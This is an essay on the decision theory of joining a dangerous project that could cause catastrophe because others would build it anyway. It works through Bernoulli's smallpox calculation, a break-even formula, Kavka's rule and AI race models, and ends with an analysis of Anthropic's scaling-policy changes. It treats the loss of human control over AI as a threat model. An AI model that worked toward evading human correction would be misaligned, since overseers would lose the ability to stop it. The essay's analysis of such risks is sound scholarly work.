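# Accepting a partly controlled risk when catastrophe seems unavoidable

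## What it means to accept a partly controlled risk

Accepting a partly controlled risk means choosing an action that could itself end in catastrophe, in the belief that the alternative is worse and that one's own care can reduce the danger somewhat. A current example is an AI company whose founders think that very capable AI might kill everyone, expect other companies to build it regardless, and build it themselves in the hope of doing so more safely. Governments have used the same reasoning to justify building nuclear weapons before an enemy could. Some climate researchers use it for solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space), and eighteenth-century physicians used it for deliberately giving healthy children smallpox.

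The argument has three steps:

1. A catastrophe is coming whatever we do.
2. A path that we partly control is less likely to end in catastrophe.
3. So we should take the partly controlled path.

By the first step, people who use the argument mean that the catastrophe will come if we abstain and leave the dangerous project to others or to nobody. If it were coming whatever we did, taking the partly controlled path wouldn't prevent it either, and there would be nothing to decide. Few of them are certain even that abstaining would lead to catastrophe, but we can calculate how probable that has to be for taking part to be the better bet.

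The third step needs a rule for choosing between options once their probabilities are known. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For illustration, suppose that catastrophe has a value of 0 and success a value of 1, and that the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent if we abstain and 30 per cent if we take part. Abstaining then has an expected value of 0.1 and taking part has one of 0.7, so the rule favours taking part, despite the 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe to which we would have contributed. Some critics deny that anyone may act on such a calculation, and others question the basis for the probabilities.

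A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape their future, though it need not kill anyone immediately. Lock-in is a state of the world, good or bad, that later generations cannot change.

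### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People who call a catastrophe unavoidable may be making any of three claims, which support different arguments.

People who call a catastrophe unavoidable may mean that someone else will cause it, because a rival company or state will build a dangerous technology whether or not we do. This supports taking part only if our entry changes who builds it first or how carefully they work. Anyone making this argument also has to consider the chance that our entry pushes the rivals to go faster. The reason for taking part would disappear if the rivals stopped, for example because of a treaty.

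People who call catastrophe unavoidable may mean that background dangers will cause it sooner or later. Pandemics, wars and natural disasters carry some risk every year, and the risk accumulates. At one chance in a thousand a year, the chance of catastrophe over a century is nearly 10 per cent. This claim does not depend on what any rival does. It supports using a dangerous technology that would end the background danger, but it does not justify rushing regardless of the risk. At the same rate, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so waiting is better if ten years of safety work would reduce the technology's risk by more than that.

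Or they may mean that each person will die anyway. Ordinary death is a catastrophe for each person, though not for humanity as a whole. Someone with few years left may have good reason to gamble on a technology that could extend life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this to a patient considering risky surgery. A treaty among rivals would not weaken this reason. But the reason is strong only for someone who adds up the lives of people now living, and much weaker for someone who asks whether humanity will still exist in a thousand years.

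### Bernoulli's calculation

The oldest careful example of accepting a partly controlled risk is smallpox inoculation. Smallpox was a background danger that returned to European cities every few years, and inoculation let people face it under conditions they chose. A practitioner put matter from a smallpox pustule under the skin of a healthy person, who usually had a mild case and was then immune for life. Sometimes the patient died. The practice reached England from Turkey in 1721, when hardly anyone thought of eradicating the disease. Eriksen (2013) points out in *Cure or protection* that this idea emerged gradually and was clearly expressed only at the end of the century.

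Daniel Bernoulli, a mathematician and physician in Basel, set out to calculate whether inoculation was worth its risk. According to Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, colleagues read his memoir to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in April 1760, and the Academy printed it six years later. Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, contains an English translation, with a commentary by Sally Blower.

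He began with a table by the astronomer Edmond Halley of how many people in Breslau survived to each age, and took 1,300 newborns, of whom 1,000 reach their first birthday. Nobody had recorded smallpox cases by age, so he made two assumptions. Each year the disease attacks one in eight of those who have not yet had it, and it kills one in eight of those it attacks. From these he derived the number s who reach age x without having had smallpox:

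s = 8P / (7e^(x/8) + 1)

Here P is the number alive at that age. The formula let him separate smallpox deaths from all others in each year. In the first year about 137 of the 1,300 infants catch smallpox and 17 die of it, so without the disease 1,017 would have reached the age of one. He then applied the death rates from other causes to this larger group to find how many would reach the age of two, and continued in the same way.

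Bernoulli added up the years lived, divided by 1,300, and got an average life of 26 years 7 months with smallpox and 29 years 9 months without it. Dietz and Heesterbeek, who reworked the problem in modern notation, get 29 years 8 months for the average without smallpox. Inoculation also killed some people, and Bernoulli assumed a death rate of 1 in 200, which he called the very worst case. Those deaths would shorten the average life by less than two months, leaving a gain of three years.

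He then asked how deadly inoculation would have to be to do neither good nor harm. The 1,300 children live a total of 34,605 years with smallpox and 38,706 without it. If inoculation at birth kills a share r of them, the totals are equal when (1 − r) × 38,706 = 34,605, which makes r about 10.6 per cent, or in his terms 100 in 943. This is lower than the 1 in 8 death rate of smallpox itself because a child who dies of natural smallpox has usually lived some years first, while deaths from inoculation, on his plan, occur at birth.

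The survivors out of 1,300 newborns, on Bernoulli's assumptions, are as follows.

| | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 15 | Age 25 | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 1,000 | 855 | 628 | 565 | 26 years 7 months |
| Inoculation that kills nobody | 1,017 | 882 | 705 | 644 | 29 years 9 months |
| Inoculation that kills 1 in 200 | 1,012 | 877 | 701 | 641 | 29 years 7 months |
| Inoculation that kills 100 in 943 | 909 | 788 | 630 | 576 | 26 years 7 months |

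Catching smallpox was less inevitable than its reputation suggested. The same assumptions imply that about six in ten newborns caught it before their mid-twenties, and that most of the rest escaped it only because they died of something else first. Bernoulli needed to know how often people caught smallpox and how often it killed them, not that everyone would catch it.

### D'Alembert's objection

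Jean d'Alembert, mathematician and co-editor of the *Encyclopédie*, attacked Bernoulli's memoir before the Academy in November 1760. In *On the Duration of Life* (1768), he restated his objection that the calculation compared two unlike things. If a person can expect to live *a* more years without inoculation and *a* + *c* with it, the *c* extra years come only after the first *a*, when old age has reduced their value. To gain them, the person must accept a chance, which d'Alembert put at 1 in 300, of losing all *a* years within the month. On Bernoulli's figures, the expected loss is about one month of life and the expected gain about three years. D'Alembert thought this comparison meaningless until somebody could say how much extra weight an immediate risk deserves and how much less a distant year is worth, and he saw only vague hypotheses on both points.

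D'Alembert supported this with an imaginary lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live a hundred years. The average is fifty years of life, more than people could ordinarily expect, yet he doubted anyone would buy a ticket. In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*, from the same year, he questioned the rule of expected value itself. He preferred a one-in-two chance of 1,000 écus to a one-in-2,000 chance of a million, although each has an expected value of 500 écus.

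The best reply is that the extra years do not come at the end of life. The gain of three years is an average. Most inoculated children gain nothing, because smallpox would not have killed them, and a minority gain decades. Bernoulli assumed that smallpox infects an eighth of the unprotected each year and kills an eighth of those infected, or one in 64 of the unprotected. The 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation is therefore about as large as the risk of four months without protection. D'Alembert is right that inoculation is more dangerous over the first month, but after four months a larger share of the inoculated group is alive, and this remains true at every later age. On these figures, someone who dreads an early death above all has a reason to inoculate.

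Four months is probably too short for a newborn. Dietz and Heesterbeek estimated the rate of infection from smallpox deaths in The Hague between 1755 and 1769 and found that it peaked at around age seven, so infants ran less risk than Bernoulli supposed. He had said that if infants proved less exposed in their first year, parents should delay inoculation until age one.

The lottery shows that people care about more than expected years, but its stakes are far from those of inoculation. In *Mathematics and Smallpox*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Körner recasts the lottery as a potion that kills at once with probability P and otherwise guarantees N more years of happy life. People might accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for a hundred more years, but perhaps no one would accept even odds for a thousand. Körner does not claim to know where he would draw the line. Inoculation does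 not require a precise answer, because the break-even risk is 21 times Bernoulli's 1 in 200. Refusing would become the better choice only if a parent considered a death from inoculation about twenty times worse than it is counted in the calculation.

D'Alembert's point is much stronger near the break-even figure. In the last row of the table, the average life is the same as without inoculation, but 138 of the 1,300 infants die at the start and the inoculated group remains smaller for about fifteen years. Bernoulli thought even this worthwhile, since the deaths would fall on "children useless to the State" and the gain on adults, but few parents would have agreed. Tröhler (2020), in *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies*, sees the quarrel as an early case of a problem medicine still has: whether a result about a group should settle what an individual does. Bernoulli held that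 the ruler's interest and a father's coincided. They very nearly did at a risk of 1 in 200, but not at 1 in 10, where an equal average would have hidden the difference.

### What the inoculators could count

Bernoulli's conclusion was well supported because others had been counting deaths for forty years. Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, reported in 1722 that natural smallpox had killed 636 of 3,405 people, and inoculation none of 61. James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society, then collected more than sixty reports from physicians and surgeons. According to Tröhler, he concluded that about 1 in 50 people died of inoculation and 1 in 7 or 8 of the natural disease. Jurin's figure for inoculation is four times Bernoulli's supposed worst case of 1 in 200, which Körner also thinks optimistic for 1760. But even at 1 in 50, the average life with inoculation is 29 years 2 months, well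 above the 26 years 7 months without it.

No record of past cases exists for superintelligence, nuclear war between great powers, or planet-scale geoengineering. Experts can give probabilities for these, and some of the estimates have reasons behind them, but nobody can calculate, for example, how often civilisations have survived building superintelligence.

Physicians also performed inoculations repeatedly. A death was a disaster for one family, but it also gave practitioners evidence they could use to improve their methods, and critics could check whether they had. AI developers and the keepers of nuclear weapons can learn from small failures in the same way. But the failure that matters most in the argument may leave nobody to learn from it, or no means of acting on the lesson.

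Families chose inoculation one at a time, whereas a company or government that builds superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everybody, including people who have seen the same estimates and would refuse. A family that distrusted the estimates for inoculation could leave its own children uninoculated, and a village could isolate its patients or have everyone inoculated at once. The choice still affected others, since parents decided for infants and an inoculated child could pass full-strength smallpox to the neighbours. Körner thinks that inoculating half of London could have left the city worse off than inoculating no one, and that it is now impossible to tell what the practice did to public health overall.

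## How the answer depends on the probability that catastrophe comes anyway

Bernoulli asked how deadly inoculation would have to be before it stopped being worthwhile. A company deciding whether to build a dangerous technology can do a similar break-even calculation, but it has to solve for the probability that others will build the technology if the company stays out.

### The threshold

The calculation uses four numbers, on a scale where catastrophe has a value of 0 and success a value of 1.

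- *a*, the probability of inevitability, is the probability that others go ahead with the project if we abstain.
- R, the rivals' risk, is the probability of catastrophe if they go ahead without us.
- Q, the risk with us, is the probability of catastrophe if we take part, counting the effect of our entry on everyone else.
- N is the value of the open future, in which nobody goes ahead. It is usually below 1, because people miss the technology's benefits and still face other dangers.

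Assume that the project goes ahead for certain if we take part. Taking part then has an expected value of 1 − Q. If we abstain, either others go ahead, which is worth 1 − R, or nobody does, which is worth N. Weighting each by its probability gives abstaining an expected value of

a(1 − R) + (1 − a)N

Taking part is better when 1 − Q is larger than this. Solving for *a* gives the threshold, a*:

a* = (N − (1 − Q)) / (N − (1 − R))

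As a base case, suppose that the project has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe without us and 20 per cent with us, and that the open future is worth 0.95. Taking part is then better if the probability that others go ahead is above a threshold of (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.70), or 60 per cent. Someone who puts that probability at 80 per cent should take part, because taking part is worth 0.80 and abstaining 0.75. If they put it at 40 per cent, they should abstain, because abstaining is then worth 0.85.

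The 60 per cent comes from comparing what we stand to gain and lose by entering. If others would have gone ahead anyway, our entry cuts the risk from 30 to 20 per cent, a gain of 10 points (hundredths of the value of success). If nobody would have gone ahead, our entry replaces a future worth 0.95 with one worth 0.80, a loss of 15 points. To break even, the gain must therefore be one and a half times as likely as the loss, which means a 60 per cent chance that others would have gone ahead.

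The formula works as a threshold only when N is above 1 − Q and Q is below R. In words, the world would be better off if nobody went ahead, but if somebody does, it is better that we are involved. Outside those conditions the answer changes:

- If our entry makes the project safer and the open future is worth less than 1 − Q, we should take part however unlikely it is that others would. The project is then worth doing for its own sake.
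- If our entry makes the project no safer and the open future is worth more than 1 − Q, inevitability gives us no reason to take part. Even if others are certain to go ahead, we would at best leave the risk where it was.
- If the project is worth doing but others would do it more safely, the rule reverses. We should take part only if *a* is below the calculated figure, because above it we would mostly be getting in the way of people who are better at it.

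Assuming that our entry makes the project certain slightly understates the case for taking part. If there were a one-in-ten chance that everyone would drop the project even after we joined, the threshold in the base case would fall from 60 to 54 per cent.

### What moves the threshold

The base-case numbers are only illustrative, and fairly small changes to them can reverse the decision.

| | R | Q | N | Gain if others would have gone ahead | Loss if nobody would have | Threshold |
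|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 10 points | 15 points | 60% |
| Small safety advantage | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 2 points | 23 points | 92% |
| Our entry makes everyone hurry | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 5 points | 20 points | 80% |
| Project nearly always fatal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 points | 85 points | 94% |
| More background risk in the open future | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.855 | 10 points | 5.5 points | 35% |

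A company that is only slightly more careful than its rivals needs to be almost sure that they would go ahead anyway before it takes part. With a safety advantage of 2 points, it gains only those 2 points if they would have gone ahead, and loses 23 points if they would not have. To justify taking part, a company therefore has to be careful enough to change the outcome substantially, even if it is already the most careful in the field.

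Other people's reactions can remove part of that advantage. Suppose our work would bring the risk down to 20 per cent, but our rivals respond to a new competitor by cutting their testing, which adds 5 points. The threshold then rises to 80 per cent. If those cuts added 10 points, there would be no case for taking part, even though our own work would be as careful as before.

The more dangerous a project is even in careful hands, the surer the people who get involved have to be that nobody can stop it. This is surprising, because people who think the technology will almost certainly kill everyone might seem to have the strongest reason to get involved. If the nearly fatal project would go ahead without them, their involvement could double the chance of survival, from 5 to 10 per cent. But if nobody else would have gone ahead, their involvement cuts that chance from 95 to 10 per cent.

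Background risk works in the other direction because it makes the future we give up less safe, so we lose less by starting a project that nobody else would have started. An N of 0.855 is the base-case value reduced by a tenth, to represent an extra 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the open future from pandemics, wars and the like. A background risk of one in a thousand a year has nearly this effect over a century. This assumes that each year's risk is independent of the last, which is doubtful where people are involved. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* points out that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 than in 1962 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely the year before.

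How bad we think the catastrophe would be also affects N. In *A small chance of disaster* (2013), John Broome argues that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, and that we have to judge how bad the disaster would be to know whether it is. That judgement affects the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of going without the technology. If extinction is immeasurably worse than missing some new medicines, then an open future free of other dangers is worth almost 1, and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. It rises no further, so even someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should take part if others are likely enough to go ahead.

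### Being unsure what others will do

Nobody knows *a* precisely, but for a single choice with no chance to learn more first, only the average of the plausible values matters. Suppose one adviser puts *a* at 30 per cent, another puts it at 90 per cent, and we trust them equally. Abstaining is worth 0.875 if the first is right and 0.725 if the second is. The average is 0.80, the same as if both had said 60 per cent. The range of estimates matters when we can find out who is right before choosing, because we could then choose differently depending on the answer.

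This follows from the rule of expected value. Stefánsson notes in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rule also makes cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 51 to 50 per cent worth exactly as much as cutting it from 1 per cent to zero, which some people find hard to accept. Someone who thinks that removing a danger completely has extra value would lean towards abstaining when the open future is really safe. In the base case both options leave a substantial risk, so this point has little effect there.

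Averaging *a* and R separately can mislead, because rivals may be most reckless when they are most determined. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one in which *a* is 90 per cent and the rivals' risk R is 40 per cent, and another in which *a* is 30 per cent and R is 20 per cent. The averages are still 60 per cent for *a* and 30 per cent for R. But others are more likely to go ahead in the reckless case, so the risk given that they go ahead is 35 per cent. If Q stays at 20 per cent, the threshold drops to 50 per cent and we should take part. However, reckless rivals probably also make the project more dangerous when we take part, which would raise the threshold again.

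A more common mistake is to estimate *a* from what rivals are doing now. *a* is the probability that they go ahead if we abstain, and they may be racing partly because we are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. What each state prefers depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure the states are that superintelligence can be built, and above all how bad they think losing control would be.

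The model has four kinds of result. When both states fear losing control enough, both pause whatever the other does, and *a* is close to zero. When they fear losing control less than being overtaken, both race, and *a* is close to one. In between, each state may be willing to pause as long as it expects the other to. Then *a* depends on whether the other state can see that we are abstaining and believes it, and a state that assumes its rival will race can cause the race it expected. In the fourth case, the leader is likely to win anyway and prefers to pause, but the state behind sees a small chance to overtake it and races. For the leader, *a* is then close to one, however openly it abstains.

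This preprint models only two players and has no measured value for its most important variable, how bad each state thinks losing control would be, so we cannot use it to determine *a*. But it does give us a good reason to distrust anyone who treats *a* as a fact about the world that their own conduct cannot change.

### When other catastrophes remain

Averting one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. Suppose humanity has only an even chance of surviving its other dangers, and the project does nothing to reduce them. This halves every value in the calculation. The threshold stays at 60 per cent because both options lose half their value, but with *a* at 80 per cent, the advantage of taking part falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Before, that advantage would have justified a sacrifice of 0.03 on the same scale, but it no longer does.

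The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), develops this into a challenge to people who think both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger is astronomically important. He begins with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

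The future is worth four centuries if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent. Getting through the present century is worth v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century, because it secures this century and a chance at the later ones. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk is therefore worth half a century to someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent a century, but a tenth as much, or a twentieth of a century, to a pessimist who puts it at 20 per cent.

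Thorstad also considers cutting the risk by a fixed fraction, since a point of risk may be easier to remove when there is more of it. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent, so the pessimist still has no advantage. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable does not help the pessimist much either. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at 20 per cent risk and fifty centuries at 0.2 per cent.

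Pessimists can still justify great efforts to reduce risk if they suppose that the danger is temporary. Thorstad gives the example of a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life is likely to follow, the person has a 64 per cent chance of surviving without any effort and should do almost anything to improve that chance. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left. The same reasoning applies to humanity. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about sixteen centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

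Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. He finds no good reason to expect humanity to become wise enough to end it, and he is not persuaded by Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk fades. That model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it.

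*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk may be much lower than he supposes. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. If Ng is right, the risk per century falls from nearly 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, and reducing it by one percentage point becomes roughly ten times as valuable in the simple model. But someone who wants to take a desperate gamble because the background danger is so great cannot use this argument.

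In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most for superintelligence, which is that AI itself ends the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Many people who favour taking part believe something like this. If they are right, success keeps its full value of 1, and the other dangers reduce only the value of the open future. The last row of the table shows this case. A background risk of 10 per cent lowers the threshold to 35 per cent, and a background risk of about 16 per cent lowers it to zero, which means we should go ahead even if nobody else would.

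Thorstad's doubts about wisdom and wealth then help the other side, since they make the open future look worse. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which Thorstad quotes, doesn't settle the matter, because much of that risk comes from AI and is already included in R and Q. The answer depends on whether a successful project would end the other dangers, and much of the optimism about taking part comes from assuming that it would.

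### When the probabilities cannot be trusted

Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact fairly well. Stefánsson thinks that for human extinction caused by AI, we arguably can't even reliably rank what is more and less likely, and that experts who offer figures would admit to guessing. The threshold formula gives a precise answer, but it would be based on such guesses, so we can reasonably ask for a rule that relies on them less.

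The simplest cautious rule, known as maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It can't separate the options here, because both can end in the same catastrophe. A more flexible version is to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across a range of probabilities, is highest. If *a* could be anything from 30 to 90 per cent, abstaining could be worth as little as 0.725, while taking part is worth 0.80 whatever *a* is, so the rule favours taking part. If Q could also be anything from 10 to 30 per cent, taking part could be worth as little as 0.70, and the rule favours abstaining. The result depends mostly on which probabilities we treat as uncertain, and people who are eager to build something tend not to doubt their own competence.

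*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes this kind of pessimism, which comes from lacking precise probabilities, from the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. The second view makes no difference if catastrophe and success are the only possible outcomes, because the option that makes catastrophe less likely is still better. It matters when there is an outcome in between, such as a future that is safe but lacks the technology's benefits.

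In 1980, the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for such choices, using the example of a superpower deciding whether to keep threatening its rival with nuclear retaliation. Keeping the threat risked nuclear war, while giving it up carried a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival. As McMahan (1986) remarks of the old argument over whether it was better to be "red" or dead, each policy made one outcome more likely and the other less likely, but guaranteed neither.

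Kavka thought that expected value could not plausibly settle this choice. He also rejected maximin, which would require accepting domination to avoid even a tiny chance of war. Under his disaster avoidance principle, we should choose the option with the lowest probability of disaster, whichever disaster it is. The principle is attractive because we need to know only which option is more likely to end in disaster, not how much more likely. He concluded that deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view (one that judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare).

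In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka says a great deal is at stake when we can reliably calculate expected values and they differ enormously. He says the same of cases where we cannot calculate them reliably but some possible outcomes are enormously better or worse than others.

Applied to our four numbers, Kavka's principle compares Q with the total chance of catastrophe if we abstain. That total depends on B, the chance of catastrophe in the open future, and the principle favours taking part when

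Q < aR + (1 − a)B

If this chance is the only reason the open future falls short of success, then N equals 1 − B, and Kavka's principle and expected value always agree. In the base case, B would be 5 per cent, and both give a threshold of 60 per cent.

Expected value and Kavka's principle give different thresholds when the open future is worth less for some reason other than a higher chance of catastrophe. Suppose that N is 0.855 because people miss the benefits of the technology, while the chance of catastrophe in the open future is still 5 per cent. Expected value gives a threshold of 35 per cent, as before. Kavka's principle still gives 60 per cent, because it ignores missed benefits. Many people will find that attractive when the benefits are cheaper goods and the disaster is extinction. Taken literally, however, the principle would also require us to give up any benefit, however large,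 for the smallest reduction in the chance of disaster.

Kavka's principle and expected value can also disagree when one disaster is worse than the other, as in Kavka's example. Suppose deterrence carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war and disarmament a 10 per cent chance of domination. Kavka's principle favours deterrence. Expected value favours it only if war is less than five times as bad as domination, and a war that killed most of humanity would surely be more than five times as bad. The principle is much safer to use when the disasters are about equally bad, as they are when the same technology threatens extinction whoever builds it.

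Rules of this kind can also be inconsistent with other criteria for rational choice. Martin Peterson proved this for certain precise versions of the precautionary principle, which calls for special care when an action might cause a catastrophe. Some defenders replied that the principle was meant for cases where probabilities are missing, but Stewart (2024) extends the proofs to those cases in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

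Someone deciding whether to join a dangerous project may find Kavka's principle hard to apply. It doesn't require exact probabilities, but we still have to know which option is more likely to end in disaster, and that depends on *a*. If *a* could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent in the base case, the chance of catastrophe from abstaining could be anywhere from 12.5 to 27.5 per cent. The chance from taking part is 20 per cent, in the middle of that range, so we can't use the principle to choose between them without a better estimate of what the others will do.

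## The case for taking part because others will go ahead

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, but builds it anyway. Its shortest explanation is in *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document describing the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers among those building the most capable models than leave that work to developers who care less about safety.

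"Coming regardless" means that *a*, the probability that others go ahead if we abstain, is at or near 1. The preference for safety-focused developers is a claim that Q, the risk with Anthropic, is lower than R, the risk if its rivals go ahead without it. If *a* is exactly 1, the value of the open future drops out of the calculation, and taking part is better as long as it reduces the risk at all. If there is some chance that the others would hold back, taking part has to reduce the risk by more. On the base-case figures, with *a* at 90 per cent, Anthropic would have to cut the risk from 30 per cent to below 27.5 per cent. Anthropic states "coming regardless" as a condition and gives no figure for how likely it is.

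Some of the reduction would come from Anthropic's own models being safer than the ones customers would otherwise use. The rest depends on its commercial success, which Anthropic says pays for research on the most capable models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. If so, Anthropic's presence also makes other companies' models safer. Q should include that effect, as well as any amount by which Anthropic's success speeds up the field.

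In a later passage Anthropic concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. It doesn't say that such a civilisation would leave AI alone. But if nobody went ahead now, people might still build AI later under those better conditions. That possibility raises N, the value of the open future, which raises the threshold and makes the bet depend more heavily on *a*.

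### The promise to pause

For more than two years Anthropic also had a rule that limited the bet. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, deals mainly with people who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and includes filters that block dangerous requests. If a model was about to reach a new capability level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

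Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct them.

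Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund count this among the main changes.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic cannot keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No such promise |
| Safeguards for more capable future models | Start strict, loosen if competitors do less | Start less strict, tighten if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
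| Security against theft of models by states | A requirement for Anthropic at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force since May 2025 | Stay in force whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem, because the total danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It kept the passage when it revised the policy later in the year.

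This is partly a claim that *a* is high, because only a developer that carries on can set the pace. It is also a claim that R is high, because the careful developer's departure leaves the frontier to the careless ones. Neither number mattered under Anthropic's old promise, which put a ceiling on the risk from its own models and treated any model above it as too dangerous, whatever competitors were doing. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can compare Q with R and release a model that is dangerous in absolute terms because the alternative looks worse. When it relies on such a comparison, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

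When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also explained what had gone wrong with the old approach. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. In biology, the evidence was ambiguous. Claude models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that it is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the matter either, especially since more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

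Some of the stricter safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, describes its security standard for stopping the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Keeping the promise could therefore mean stopping, perhaps for years. That doesn't show that Anthropic would be right to go ahead without such protection, because whether stopping would be worse depends, again, on *a* and R.

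Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later accepted it, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. They still have two worries that affect the calculation. The first is that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks may now loosen theirs without publishing more in return. If so, Anthropic's revision will have raised the risk from its rivals' models, which counts towards Q. The second is that Anthropic doesn't seem to be pushing for regulation as hard as they think a company that blames a collective action problem should.

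They also complained that Anthropic would mostly be grading its own work. Anthropic has since partly addressed this in version 3.2 (29 April 2026), which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report.

### Why stopping alone might do harm

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks it was never a good idea for companies to promise to pause alone. In 2023 he helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the original idea for such policies. He says the aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was not a core goal.

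Karnofsky believes that if a leading AI company paused, some companies not far behind would see an opportunity rather than a warning. He therefore denies that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a pause. To rule out a prisoner's dilemma, Karnofsky needs the stronger claim that these companies would rather race than have everyone stop, and so would turn down even a binding offer of a joint pause.

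If he is right, *a* is close to 1 for the leader, as in the case Roussel and colleagues model, where the state that is behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Karnofsky does not name the companies, which makes the claim hard to check. The claim also fits awkwardly with the policy he helped write, since a collective action problem is normally one in which everyone would gain from joint restraint. The remedy is much the same on either view, because companies that prefer to race will stop only if a law makes them.

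Karnofsky's next reason is that a developer will become unable to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company bound by a strict promise would have to stop at the start of this long uncertain period, when it has the least evidence to persuade anyone else to stop.

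A pause at that point could look like a false alarm. Karnofsky expects that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic seem deluded, encouraged its competitors, and probably helped them raise money and hire staff. He compares the situation to a contest in which an offer of a draw is most believable when it comes from the player who is ahead. If a company falls behind and then calls for everybody to stop, people may suspect it is asking because it is losing.

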